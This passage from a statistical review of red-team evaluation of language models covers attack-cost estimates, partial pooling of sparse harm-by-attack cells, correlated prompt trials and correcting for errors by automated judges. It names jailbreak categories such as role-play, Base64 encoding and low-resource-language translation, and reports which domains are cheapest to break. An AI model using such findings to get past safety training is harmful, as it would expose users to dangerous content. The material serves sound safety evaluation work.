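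Cost is a better measure of an attacker's difficulties than success rate, and it stays meaningful when most attacks fail. The method also finds strong attacks with relatively few tests and is rarely misled by lucky successes. An attack had to work on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72. If all 1,500 attacks had a true rate of 20% in some domain, about 84 would pass the first round by luck, but there would be only about an 8% chance that any of them also passed the second.

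Cells with no universal attack are as hard to rank by cost as by success rate. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that would work, so an attacker would need at least 333 attempts on average. Timm and colleagues convert this into a lower bound on cost of $14,200, which is the same for all 12 such combinations of system and domain. The bound applies to random search through their list of techniques, which leaves out attacks that adapt to the system's responses.

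The estimates also depend on assumptions about how the attacker works. The order of the systems stayed the same under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried, but the order of the domains changed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical weapons are the cheapest domain to break if the attacker screens attacks first. Without screening, chemical weapons cost $3,300 to break, more than radiological and nuclear weapons ($2,800) or explosives ($1,900). A developer using these costs to decide which domain to fix first would therefore choose differently depending on whether the attacker is assumed to screen.

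Their results also weaken the argument that averages are useless for predicting where skilled attackers will succeed. The expert's attacks were far more successful than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's 500 attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random attacks. But the expert's attacks mostly did best in the same domains where random attacks had the highest average success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and system for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average rate was therefore a good guide to where an expert would succeed, but it was based on thousands of attempts per domain, and a cell with five trials can't provide the same guidance.

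### Attacks that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

Another objection, from Kaur, is that an attack with a high success rate may not help a red team tell whether a system is unsafe or acceptably safe. If the attack works 90% of the time on both kinds of system, its result doesn't distinguish between them.

Let q₁ be the probability that the attack succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A success multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by q₁/q₀, and a failure multiplies them by (1−q₁)/(1−q₀). Kaur's examples, which are illustrative and don't describe real attacks, give these results:

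| q₁ | q₀ | Effect of a success on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | × 9 | × 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | × 1.06 | × 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | × 1 | × 1 |

All three attacks would have the same success rate against an unsafe system, but one failure of the first attack is stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the second. That one failure also provides about as much evidence as 4,400 harmless responses on a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Kaur concludes that looking for attacks that separate safe from unsafe systems is more efficient than enlarging a benchmark.

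This argument is good for judging a whole system but less relevant to choosing what to fix. An attack that works on every system, including the ones considered acceptable, still leaves this system's users exposed.

Measuring the two probabilities also takes extra work. To estimate q₁, the red team needs a reference model known to have the harmful capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. If the team can only put an upper limit on q₀, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of how well the attack separates the two kinds of system.

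Small samples are a problem here too, because each trial is a whole adaptive campaign and it is hard to run many. If a team runs a campaign five times on each reference model and succeeds five times on the unsafe one and once on the acceptable one, the Wilson intervals are 57–100% for q₁ and 4–62% for q₀. These intervals overlap, so even such a lopsided result leaves it unclear how well the campaign separates safe systems from unsafe ones.

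## Whether cells are alike enough to pool

Partial pooling helps if the success rates of a cell's neighbours are a good guide to its own. The neighbours may be all the other cells in the table or only those that share its harm category, attack type or transformation. If they are a poor guide, pooling can make a serious weakness look average. Supporters and critics of pooling mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how well neighbours predict one another in red-team tables and how far a model can avoid pulling an exceptional cell's estimate toward the average.

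### What exchangeability means

Pooling towards a common average treats the cells as exchangeable. This means assuming that, before testing, an analyst couldn't use the cells' labels to predict which would have high success rates. The true rates can still differ a lot.

Exchangeability therefore depends on what people know before the test. A high attack success rate for Welsh phishing requests does not violate it, because a common distribution allows for some high rates. But if the developer knew in advance that the system's safety training contained almost no Welsh, the Welsh cells were not exchangeable with the English ones.

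The cells also have to measure the same thing, so cells with different judges or numbers of attempts per prompt are not exchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode to stay the same across different wordings of a prompt.

Analysts sometimes make these judgements implicitly by merging categories. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) started with 19 categories of attack prompts, dropped two small ones and merged five others into what it calls semantically adjacent categories. Weapons and explosives went into violence, and self-harm went into hate speech. The merging was meant to provide enough prompts per category for a different kind of analysis, and may have been adequate for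 that. But the merged categories would be a bad basis for pooling success rates, because a system that refuses hateful requests may respond quite differently to questions about self-harm.

### Putting known differences into the model

Suppose a developer runs a separate classifier on weapons requests. The weapons cells have 3 successes in 150 trials, and all the other cells have 60 in 300. Pooling across the whole table gives an estimate of 14% for an untested weapons cell. An analyst who knows about the classifier would guess about 2%.

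The remedy is to add the classifier to the model as a predictor:

logit p = μ + β × (1 if the classifier covers the cell, otherwise 0) + the other effects

The coefficient β is the average difference that the classifier makes on the log-odds scale. The model then shrinks each cell towards the rate for cells with the same protection, so cells only have to be exchangeable within each of those two groups. Without the predictor, the gap between 2% and 20% counts as unexplained variation, so the model estimates a larger spread and pools every cell less.

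*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, uses kidney function scores from 157 healthy volunteers, which fell with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the regression line predicted −1.46 for that age. Shrinking the score towards the line, with a measurement variance of 1, keeps about 70% of the difference between the two and gives an estimate of −0.45. Shrinking it towards the average of all the volunteers would have ignored the known decline with age.

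How often a request succeeds with no defence may be one of a red team's best predictors of attack success. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied whether different jailbreak defences fail on the same harmful requests. Across 15 pairs of defences, the average correlation between their failures was 0.585. It fell to 0.171 after adjusting for how often each request succeeded with no defence.

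Analysts should choose predictors from what they knew before testing. Otherwise they can always find some property that a high-rate cell happens to have, and the model will then treat noise as an effect of that property.

### One weak cell among twenty

Pooling is dangerous when a cell has a weakness that nobody had reason to expect. Suppose 19 cells have a true rate of 10%, one has a true rate of 70%, and the red team runs five trials in each.

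The weak cell ranks first about as often with any of the methods below, because all the cells have the same number of trials. Based on binomial probabilities, it ranks first alone in 81% of tables and ties for first in another 14%. The methods differ mainly in a few per cent of tables, where the normal model estimates a spread of zero and ties all 20 cells.

The methods give different estimates of attack success in the weak cell. The table compares them by varying that cell's result while holding the other 19 cells at a typical result: eleven with no successes, six with one and two with two. The normal column uses the earlier shrinkage formula with a moment estimate of the spread. The last two columns use a cap and a two-group model, both explained below.

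| Weak cell's successes in 5 | Probability | Observed rate | Normal | Capped | Two-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 40% | 14% | 25% | 14% |
| 3 | 31% | 60% | 28% | 45% | 30% |
| 4 | 36% | 80% | 50% | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 17% | 100% | 75% | 84% | 86% |
| Average estimate | | 70% | 42% | 55% | 50% |
| Average error, weak cell | | 17 points | 30 points | 20 points | 25 points |
| Average error, other cells | | 12 points | 5 points | 5 points | 1.5 points |

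(The averages include the 3% of cases in which the weak cell has one success or none. The errors are absolute differences from the true rate.)

The normal model more than halves the error for the 19 ordinary cells but nearly doubles it for the weak one. A developer who fixes the cell with the highest estimate would still usually pick the weak cell, but a developer who fixes every cell estimated above 50% would usually miss it, because its pooled estimate exceeds 50% only when all five attacks succeed.

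Pooling can also lower the weak cell's rank if the cells have different numbers of trials. When the weak cell has three successes in five trials, the fitted prior weight is about 10 trials. With that weight and the same group mean, a cell with 31 successes in 100 trials would get an estimate of 29% and rank above the weak cell.

A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the same pattern. It used ten quantities, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one outlier at 4, each measured with a variance of 1. Over 1,000 runs, James–Stein shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the other nine quantities, but it raised the outlier's average squared error from 1.08 to 2.04.

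### Distributions that allow for exceptions

The normal model shrinks the weak cell so much because a normal distribution makes a cell that far from the others very improbable. An analyst who thinks such cells occur can choose a distribution that gives them more probability.

Pericchi and Perez compared three distributions for this purpose. With a normal distribution, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way to the average, so the most extreme result moves furthest. With a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails, the distance moved levels off as results get more extreme. With a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still, the distance eventually falls almost to zero. Near the average, both heavy-tailed distributions move estimates slightly more than the normal one does. When Pericchi and Perez applied the distributions to the 18 baseball players, the 80% prediction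 intervals from their Cauchy models included Roberto Clemente's later average of .346, but those from the normal models did not.

A two-group distribution describes the exceptions explicitly. In the version used for the table, each cell has a 1-in-20 chance of being unusual, in which case every true rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. All other cells share one ordinary rate, which the model estimates from the data. The probability that a cell with k successes is unusual is

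(0.05 × 1/6) / (0.05 × 1/6 + 0.95 × P(k))

where P(k) is the binomial probability of k successes at the ordinary rate. The 1/6 is there because an unusual cell is equally likely to have any number of successes from 0 to 5.

If the weak cell has four successes, P(4) is about 0.0005, so the probability that the cell is unusual is 94% and its estimate stays near 68%. With three successes, P(3) is about 0.013, the probability is only 40%, and the estimate falls to 30%, hardly better than under the normal model. The two-group model therefore keeps a weak cell's estimate high only if the cell's own trials are strong evidence that it is unusual, and three successes in five are not quite enough.

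Its results also depend on the assumed share of unusual cells, which a table this small can't determine. If that share were one in five, the estimate for a cell with three successes would rise from 30% to about 50%, but the estimate for an ordinary cell with two successes by luck would also rise, from 14% to 22%. The example also makes this model look better than it would on a real table, because the ordinary cells all share a single rate. In a real table their rates would vary, and three successes in an ordinary cell would be even less surprising.

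Medical statisticians use a similar model in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients at once. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* describes the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX. Each patient group k has a chosen prior probability πₖ of belonging to the pool. With probability 1 − πₖ, the model analyses it on its own:

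logit pₖ ~ Normal(μ, σ²) with probability πₖ (pooled)

logit pₖ ~ Normal(mₖ, νₖ²) with probability 1 − πₖ (separate)

The analyst sets mₖ and νₖ in advance for each group. A red team could give a lower πₖ to cells it already suspects are different, such as those for a new type of attack. But this doesn't remove the trade-off. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, warn that borrowing can improve power and precision in small groups but can also bias estimates and inflate error rates.

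### Capping how far a cell can move

Efron and Morris proposed a simpler protection, the limited-translation estimator. It uses the pooled estimate unless that would move the cell too far from its observed rate. For a cell above the average, the estimate is the larger of

pooled estimate and observed rate − D × SE

and the rule works the other way round for a cell below the average. D is the largest movement allowed, in standard errors. The capped column in the table uses D = 1, with the standard error calculated from the overall rate. Fay and Herriot used the same limit for their income estimates.

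In the baseball data, a one-standard-error cap would raise Clemente's estimate from .294 to .334 and lose only about 10% of the overall gain from shrinkage, according to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. Efron and Morris also calculated a tighter cap of 0.68 standard errors. It reduced the largest possible expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for a player's own average, and kept 80% of the gain. It raised Clemente's estimate to .351, close to the actual .346.

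However, the cap protects lucky and unlucky results just as it protects real exceptions. Thurman Munson hit only .178 at first and then .316 for the rest of the season. Full shrinkage predicted .244, and the tighter cap lowered that to .218, further from his later average. His error was the largest under every method.

In the 20-cell example, there is a 15% chance that at least one ordinary cell has three or more successes by luck, and the cap would keep that cell's estimate near 45% or higher. A red team that would rather investigate a false lead than miss a real weakness may accept this. The cap is easy to explain because its only setting is how far the data can move an estimate. It still halves the average error for the ordinary cells, so it is a reasonable default when nobody can defend a particular distribution.

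### Accuracy in other AI evaluations

Two 2024 studies were early tests of pooling across crossed groups in AI evaluation. Both were about fairness, or whether an AI system makes more mistakes for some groups than others. Here a cell is a group defined by several traits, such as Hispanic women over 80.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict readmission from hospital records of diabetes patients. They treated its results on 73,988 admissions as the true values. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 records each and estimated six performance measures for 32 combinations of race, age and sex. Nearly half of those groups had fewer than 25 records in a sample, and a quarter had fewer than 10.

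Their method gives each race, age group and sex an effect, along with one for each exact combination. It chooses the effects that minimise

Σ (prediction − observed rate)² / variance + λ × (sum of the absolute effects)

Pooling ranges from none when λ is zero to complete when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The simpler James–Stein and empirical Bayes methods, which don't use the table's structure, were also much more accurate. The three methods had similar accuracy, though structured regression tended to be best for small groups. Its confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than those from separate estimates.

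*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) used a normal distribution with separate spreads for the overall level, each attribute and their combinations, much like the multilevel model for harms, attacks and transformations. On the diabetes data and census data, it was significantly more accurate than the alternatives, including structured regression, and it again helped small groups most. On speech recognition, it did about as well as a James–Stein method.

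They also found that including effects of single attributes made the model's estimates substantially more accurate, but adding effects for pairs of attributes made them slightly worse. If red-team tables behaved the same way, an analyst would gain little by modelling interactions between pairs of factors.

Results from related tests helped further. When SureMap also used summaries from other US states to evaluate an income model in one state, it typically halved the error of separate estimates and improved the results for 48 of 50 states and territories. In speech recognition, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 on every task. With data from only one other task, SureMap beat the methods that used a single task. A red team could use results from earlier versions of a system in the same way.

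These studies are good evidence that pooling reduces average error in small groups. They are weaker evidence about red teaming, because neither used attacks and both report averages over groups instead of the error for the most unusual group. They also share two authors and the diabetes data, so they are not fully independent. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates tend to understate disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. In a red-team table, the same bias would make the weakest cells look safer than they are.

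Later work in medicine has the same gap. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports a lack of simulation studies comparing models that pool one factor at a time with models that include all factors together. It does cite evidence from identical Phase III trials that shrinkage can predict results in patient subgroups better than standard estimates.

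### How much attack success depends on combinations

The larger the interactions between harm, attack and transformation, the less a cell's neighbours can say about it.

Ford and colleagues published success rates that allow a rough estimate for three other factors. The rates cover 16 combinations of four AI systems, two languages, and prompts with or without an image. In an analysis of variance, the system accounts for 84% of the variation in these rates, the average effects of language and image together account for 4%, and interactions, mostly between system and language, account for 12%.

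Most of the 84% is the difference between safer and less safe systems, so interactions are not as small as that figure makes them look. Within a system, only about a quarter of the variation follows a pattern common to all four systems, and the rest is specific to that system.

The previous generation of these systems differed even more in how they responded to images. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) tested them in English with the same prompts. Using an image reduced the attack success rate from 30.1% to 8.4% for GPT-4o but raised it from 31.9% to 45.4% for Qwen VL Plus, so the average effect of an image would have been wrong for both.

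Language can also change which attacks work. In Ford and colleagues' model, Spanish lowered the odds of success for role-play (odds ratio 0.45) and raised them for prompts with a harmful image (odds ratio 1.58). A model with a single effect for Spanish would average these opposite changes.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also found large interactions in the safety scores of five models on four benchmarks, with each model run in four kinds of scaffold (the software that manages a model's prompts and steps). The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance, though that share is very uncertain with only five models. The study's measure of how reliably an overall score separates the models was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

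Harm categories may matter less on average. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attack success rates that Maple and colleagues report for 11 hazards have a standard deviation of only about 2.5 percentage points, partly from sampling error. Shrinking a cell's estimate towards its hazard's average would therefore have almost the same effect as shrinking it towards the overall average. But each hazard's average covers many attacks and eight systems, and could hide large differences between individual cells.

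Differences between individual requests are often larger than any of these. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* estimated that harmful behaviours differed with a standard deviation of 2.73 on the log-odds scale, and that these differences accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. Around a midpoint of 18.7%, about two thirds of behaviours have success rates between 1.5% and 78%. Ford and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.74 between their prompts. An apparent interaction in a small cell may therefore only mean that the cell happened to get easy prompts.

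None of these studies estimates how much attack success within one system depends on the particular combination of harm, attack and transformation. The results for language and images are a reason to expect interactions large enough to matter, so a model for red-team data should include interaction terms, even though they did not help in SureMap's fairness tests.

### Checks a report can run

The most direct check is cross-validation, in which the analyst compares the model's errors on left-out trials with the errors from using each cell's observed rate and from using the overall rate. This works even when cells are small, because the analyst adds up the errors across the whole table. Leaving out whole prompts is better than leaving out individual trials, because a poor model can look accurate if it was fitted to other attempts on the same prompts.

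However, a good average score can hide the failure that matters most. In the 20-cell example, the normal model has roughly half the average squared error of the observed rates across the table, but nearly three times their squared error for the weak cell. The model would still score better in cross-validation, so the report should list the cells with the worst predictions as well as the average.

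Printing the observed rate next to the pooled estimate would show readers which cells pooling changed most. Any cell whose estimate moved by more than one standard error should have a note. When the weak cell has four successes in five attempts, pooling lowers its estimate from 80% to 50%, or almost two standard errors.

An analyst can also test whether each cell's result is plausible under the model, but should leave that cell out of the fit, because a weak cell can increase the estimated spread enough to make its own result look plausible. With the weak cell included, the fitted beta distribution gives a 2.4% chance of four or more successes in five, which is unremarkable among 20 cells. Fitted to the other 19 cells, the model gives a chance of about 0.08%, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.25% for 20 tests. If the cell had three successes instead, the chance would be about 1.2%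 and the test would not flag it, so a table without flagged cells may still contain a weak one.

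## Whether trials are independent and judged correctly

All the methods so far treat a cell's n trials as n independent pieces of evidence and its k recorded successes as k real successes. If the trials largely repeat one another, or the judge is often wrong, any of these methods can produce a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

### Repeated attempts on the same prompt

Red teams often send each prompt several times. Some prompts nearly always work and others almost never do, so the team learns less from repeating a prompt than from trying a new one. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts with the same prompt. It is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if every prompt either always works or never does.

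A single attempt has variance p(1−p). The sum of m attempts with one prompt contains m of these variances and m(m−1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1−p). Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

p(1−p)/m × (1 + (m−1)ρ)

This is 1 + (m−1)ρ times the variance for independent attempts. A cell with n trials, m for each prompt, therefore has an effective sample size of

n / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

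| How the red team divides 120 trials | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 prompts, 1 attempt each | 120 | 120 |
| 24 prompts, 5 attempts each | 55 | 40 |
| 12 prompts, 10 attempts each | 32 | 22 |
| 4 prompts, 30 attempts each | 12 | 8 |

However often the team repeats 12 prompts, the effective sample size can't exceed 12/ρ, or 40 if ρ is 0.3.

Cell A in the constructed table had 24 successes in 120 trials and a Wilson interval of 14–28%. If those trials came from 12 prompts and ρ is 0.3, the interval should be about 10–37%. Partial pooling would also give the cell's own rate too much weight, 76% instead of 47% for the same prior weight. The prior weight would be wrong too, because the moment formula would count differences between prompts as real differences between cells.

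Corrections for multiple comparisons fail badly when repeated trials of the same prompt are correlated. Suppose that each cell's 24 trials in the earlier table of 121 identical cells are six prompts tried four times each. If ρ is 0.3 and the prompts' success rates follow a beta distribution, a cell reaches the Bonferroni cutoff of 13 successes about 0.45% of the time. The chance of at least one false finding in the table rises from 1.2% to about 42%, even if every cell uses different prompts.

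Seeing no successes is also weaker evidence of safety when trials are not independent. Suppose a system always answers 5% of harmful prompts and never answers the rest. A red team that tries 30 prompts ten times each has a 21% chance of seeing no successes. If those 300 trials were independent, seeing no successes would rule out a success rate of 1% or higher at 95% confidence.

### How much prompts differ

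*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* gives a rough value for ρ. Its regression estimated a variance of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between the people rating the responses, both on the log-odds scale. A logistic model also implies a chance variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The share due to prompts is

3.67 / (3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29) = 0.50

This correlation applies to a continuous tendency underlying each yes-or-no outcome. The effective sample size formula uses the correlation between the outcomes themselves, which is lower. It is about 0.3 with this much variation between prompts and an average success rate of 18.7%.

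Neither figure directly measures repeated attempts. The study collected one response per prompt from each of four systems and had several people rate it. Attempts on a single system could be more alike, because some prompts exploit a weakness particular to that system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that differences between harmful behaviours accounted for a larger share, 69%.

A multilevel model can allow for this by adding an effect for each prompt and estimating the spread of these effects from the data. The effects also help distinguish an easy set of shared prompts from a weak harm category.

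Differences in how easy the seed prompts are may explain the differences between hazards in the MLCommons benchmark. Each hazard's 24 seeds produce at most 2,112 attacked responses, or 88 per seed. If responses to the same seed have a correlation of 0.09, the choice of seeds alone would produce the standard deviation of 2.5 points between hazards, even if the hazards did not really differ. Responses from different systems under different attacks are probably less alike than repeated attempts, but a correlation of 0.09 requires only slight similarity.

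### Different prompts that are nearly the same

Trials can be dependent even when each prompt is sent only once, because many prompt sets contain near-copies. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that finds groups of near-copies automatically.

It first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm then merges the closest prompts until a chosen number of groups remains. All prompts in a group share one success rate, which has a uniform prior. The right number of groups is unknown, so the model tries many and weights each by how probable it makes the observed results. The overall rate is an unweighted average of the group rates, so a group of twenty near-copies counts as much as one unusual prompt in its own group.

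Llewellyn and colleagues tested this on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses. They ran every prompt 25 times on each of two models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Treating each prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

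Grouping similar prompts also changed a comparison between Mamba and Pythia in a test of whether models produce terminal control codes. The simple averages were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. After grouping, the rates were 26% and 24%. With groups labelled by hand, they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. The way a team weights similar prompts can therefore shift the rates by more than the difference it is trying to measure.

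Both models are small and old, so the results may not carry over to current systems trained to refuse harmful requests. The held-out test was also fairly easy, because Llewellyn and colleagues put prompts from the same hand-labelled groups in each part of the data. The test therefore measured how well the model predicts more prompts of familiar kinds.

For Mamba on the control-code test, the corrected interval was 24–28%, much narrower than the 22–40% from the simple method. It is narrower because it covers only the average over the groups already in the test set, which 25 runs per prompt measure quite precisely. A red team that wants to know about other prompts needs a wider interval.

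### Planning how many sources to use

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can predict how much precision a team loses by drawing its problems from few sources. One test used school mathematics questions, where each template yields many versions with different names and numbers. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten versions of each of ten templates. With the ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score only about half the time.

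The correlation between versions of a template was 0.74. At that level, going from five to ten versions per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. Programming tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04, so a team can't assume the same correlation for every kind of source.

A pilot with 15 other mathematics questions predicted the loss of precision well. The simple formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow 2.8 times, and it grew 3.5 times. Most of the gap arose because the 100-template test used much of a limited pool of templates, which made its scores unusually stable. A version of the formula that allowed for this predicted growth of 3.49 times, against a measured 3.52. Widening the ordinary intervals by a factor of √(1 + (m−1)ρ) raised their coverage to 93% for the ten-template test.

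The same correction worked poorly for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was only 76%, which is a reason for red teams that report break rates to be cautious about using it. Qiu's tests involved no attacks, so they support the method but not any particular ρ for a red-team table.

Qiu first split the templates at random and found that many pilot questions reappeared in the test data in a harder version, which made the correction for 16 attempts look better than it was. The same problem can arise when one harmful request is translated into Welsh, encoded in Base64 and put in a role-play wrapper, so a team that checks its model on held-out data should hold out all versions of a request together.

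### Correcting for a judge's errors

Extra trials don't reduce the bias from a judge's errors, but a team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for it. Let θ be the true success rate. The judge records a success for the real successes it catches and for the safe responses it wrongly flags:

observed rate = θ × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

Solving for θ gives

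θ = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper on disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' responses.

The denominator, J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and harmful responses equally often. The correction divides the standard error by J, so a poor judge makes the corrected rate very noisy. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates adds to the noise. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points, partly because the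 test's estimated false-positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV.

The MLCommons benchmark shows what can go wrong. Maple and colleagues report that their judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. The observed success rate under attack was 18.65%, so the corrected rate would be

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.379 − 0.164) = −0.42

A success rate of −42% is impossible. If no attack had worked, a judge with these error rates would still have flagged about 37.9% of responses. The rate for every hazard is below that, and so is the 35.7% for the most successful attack category.

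This correction is known to produce negative estimates, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) noted about COVID-19 surveys in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. Sampling error can produce a slightly negative estimate when the true rate is near zero. An estimate this far below zero almost certainly means that the error rates don't apply to the benchmark's responses. Edwards and colleagues draw the same conclusion when error rates are incompatible with the observed data.

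The published error rates come from a different set of responses than the benchmark's. MLCommons had people label 859 responses from only 15 seed prompts and from 12 systems instead of the benchmark's eight. That set contained no examples of two attacks added to the benchmark later. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, but a single person labelled the rest. The mix of responses may also have differed. Plain refusals are easy to judge, so a benchmark with more of them would have fewer false positives.

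The benchmark's own results limit how high its false-positive rate can be. It can't average more than 18.65% under attack, because then even a table with no real successes would show too many. If the judge still misses 16.4% of harmful responses, the true average success rate could be anything from 0% to 22%:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 5% | 17% |
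| 10% | 12% |
| 15% | 5% |
| 18.65% | 0% |

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They grade each system relative to a reference system, which removes some of the error common to all systems but not errors that vary between systems, attacks or hazards. The negative result is a strong reason to expect such variation.

### Errors that differ from cell to cell

A judge with the same error rates in every cell would shrink the differences between cells but leave their order unchanged. With J at 0.457, a true difference of 40 points would appear as 18. But suppose two attacks both succeed 10% of the time and the judge misses 16% of successes for both. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses to one attack and 30% to the other, their observed success rates will be about 13% and 35%.

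A multilevel model would make this worse, because it would treat the excess as a real effect of the second attack and raise the estimates for every sparsely tested cell involving that attack.

In an extreme case reported by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks translated into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a keyword search, but 2.7% when judged by a language model. Keyword searches usually count a response as a success if it lacks familiar refusal phrases, so they can easily count a refusal in another language as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which changing the judge reversed which of two Claude models looked more vulnerable.

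More sophisticated judges also vary in accuracy. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. The same attack could therefore have a high measured success rate with one judge and a very low one with another.

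*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against 6,642 human labels of responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. Judge accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For plain harmful requests, one judge was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B, in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Using several judges did not reliably solve this, because nearly all of them gave the same wrong label on some requests.

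Those accuracy figures are probably too pessimistic for a whole table. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, so the sample left out most of the easy refusals. But false positives are the errors that matter when an attack makes many attempts and any flagged response counts as a success. On one model, an attack that keeps sampling variations of a prompt had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

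Using error rates from another system is risky because any mismatch in them grows by a factor of about 1/J in the corrected estimate (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). With the MLCommons figures, 1/J is 2.2. If the true success rate is 20%, using a false-positive rate that is 5 points too high lowers the corrected estimate by roughly 9 points. On biology questions, Fiedler found that the same judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Sharing error rates between models reversed the sign of one comparison, and the interval excluded the true value.

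Few cells have enough responses to measure the judge's error rates separately. If a judge flags 38% of safe responses, estimating that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 94 safe responses, but an MLCommons cell has at most 24 responses of any kind. In a cell this small, people can label every response and skip the correction. Human labels are also imperfect. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, agreement between raters was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But more than half of the disagreements about Claude were over whether a harmless response counted as a refusal, which doesn't affect the success rate.

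### Modelling the judge and the system together

If there are too many responses for people to label, a model can estimate the judge's errors along with the success rates. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, add effects for graders to the kind of regression used for the systems under test. A version for a red-team table could be

logit P(grader records a success) = the cell's effects + G(grader) + GA(grader, attack)

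People and the automated judge grade some of the same responses. The G terms then estimate how much more readily the judge records a success than people do, and the GA terms estimate how that tendency varies between attacks. Partial pooling keeps the GA terms small for attacks with few human labels.

Dubois and colleagues use similar terms to test whether a judge favours responses from its own model family, or grades particular questions unusually strictly. They also show that low agreement between graders can come from consistent differences in strictness, which a statistical model can correct, as well as from random disagreement. All their examples use simulated data, so they don't show how accurate the method would be on real attacks.

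A single shift on the log-odds scale can't fully describe a judge that both flags safe responses and misses harmful ones. An alternative is to give each attack its own false-positive and false-negative rates, drawn from distributions estimated across attacks, and to restrict the true success rate to between 0 and 100%, which rules out an estimate such as −42%. But with few human labels, the estimates would depend heavily on the priors for the error rates, so the report should show how much the estimates change under other reasonable priors.

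### Using a small random sample of human labels

Another approach corrects the average without estimating the two error rates. Suppose a judge flags 25% of the 264 responses in a harm category as successes, and people label a random sample of 40 of the 264. The judge flagged 30% of the sample, but people counted only 20% as successes. In the sample, the judge overstated the rate by 10 points, so the corrected rate for the category is 25% − 10% = 15%.

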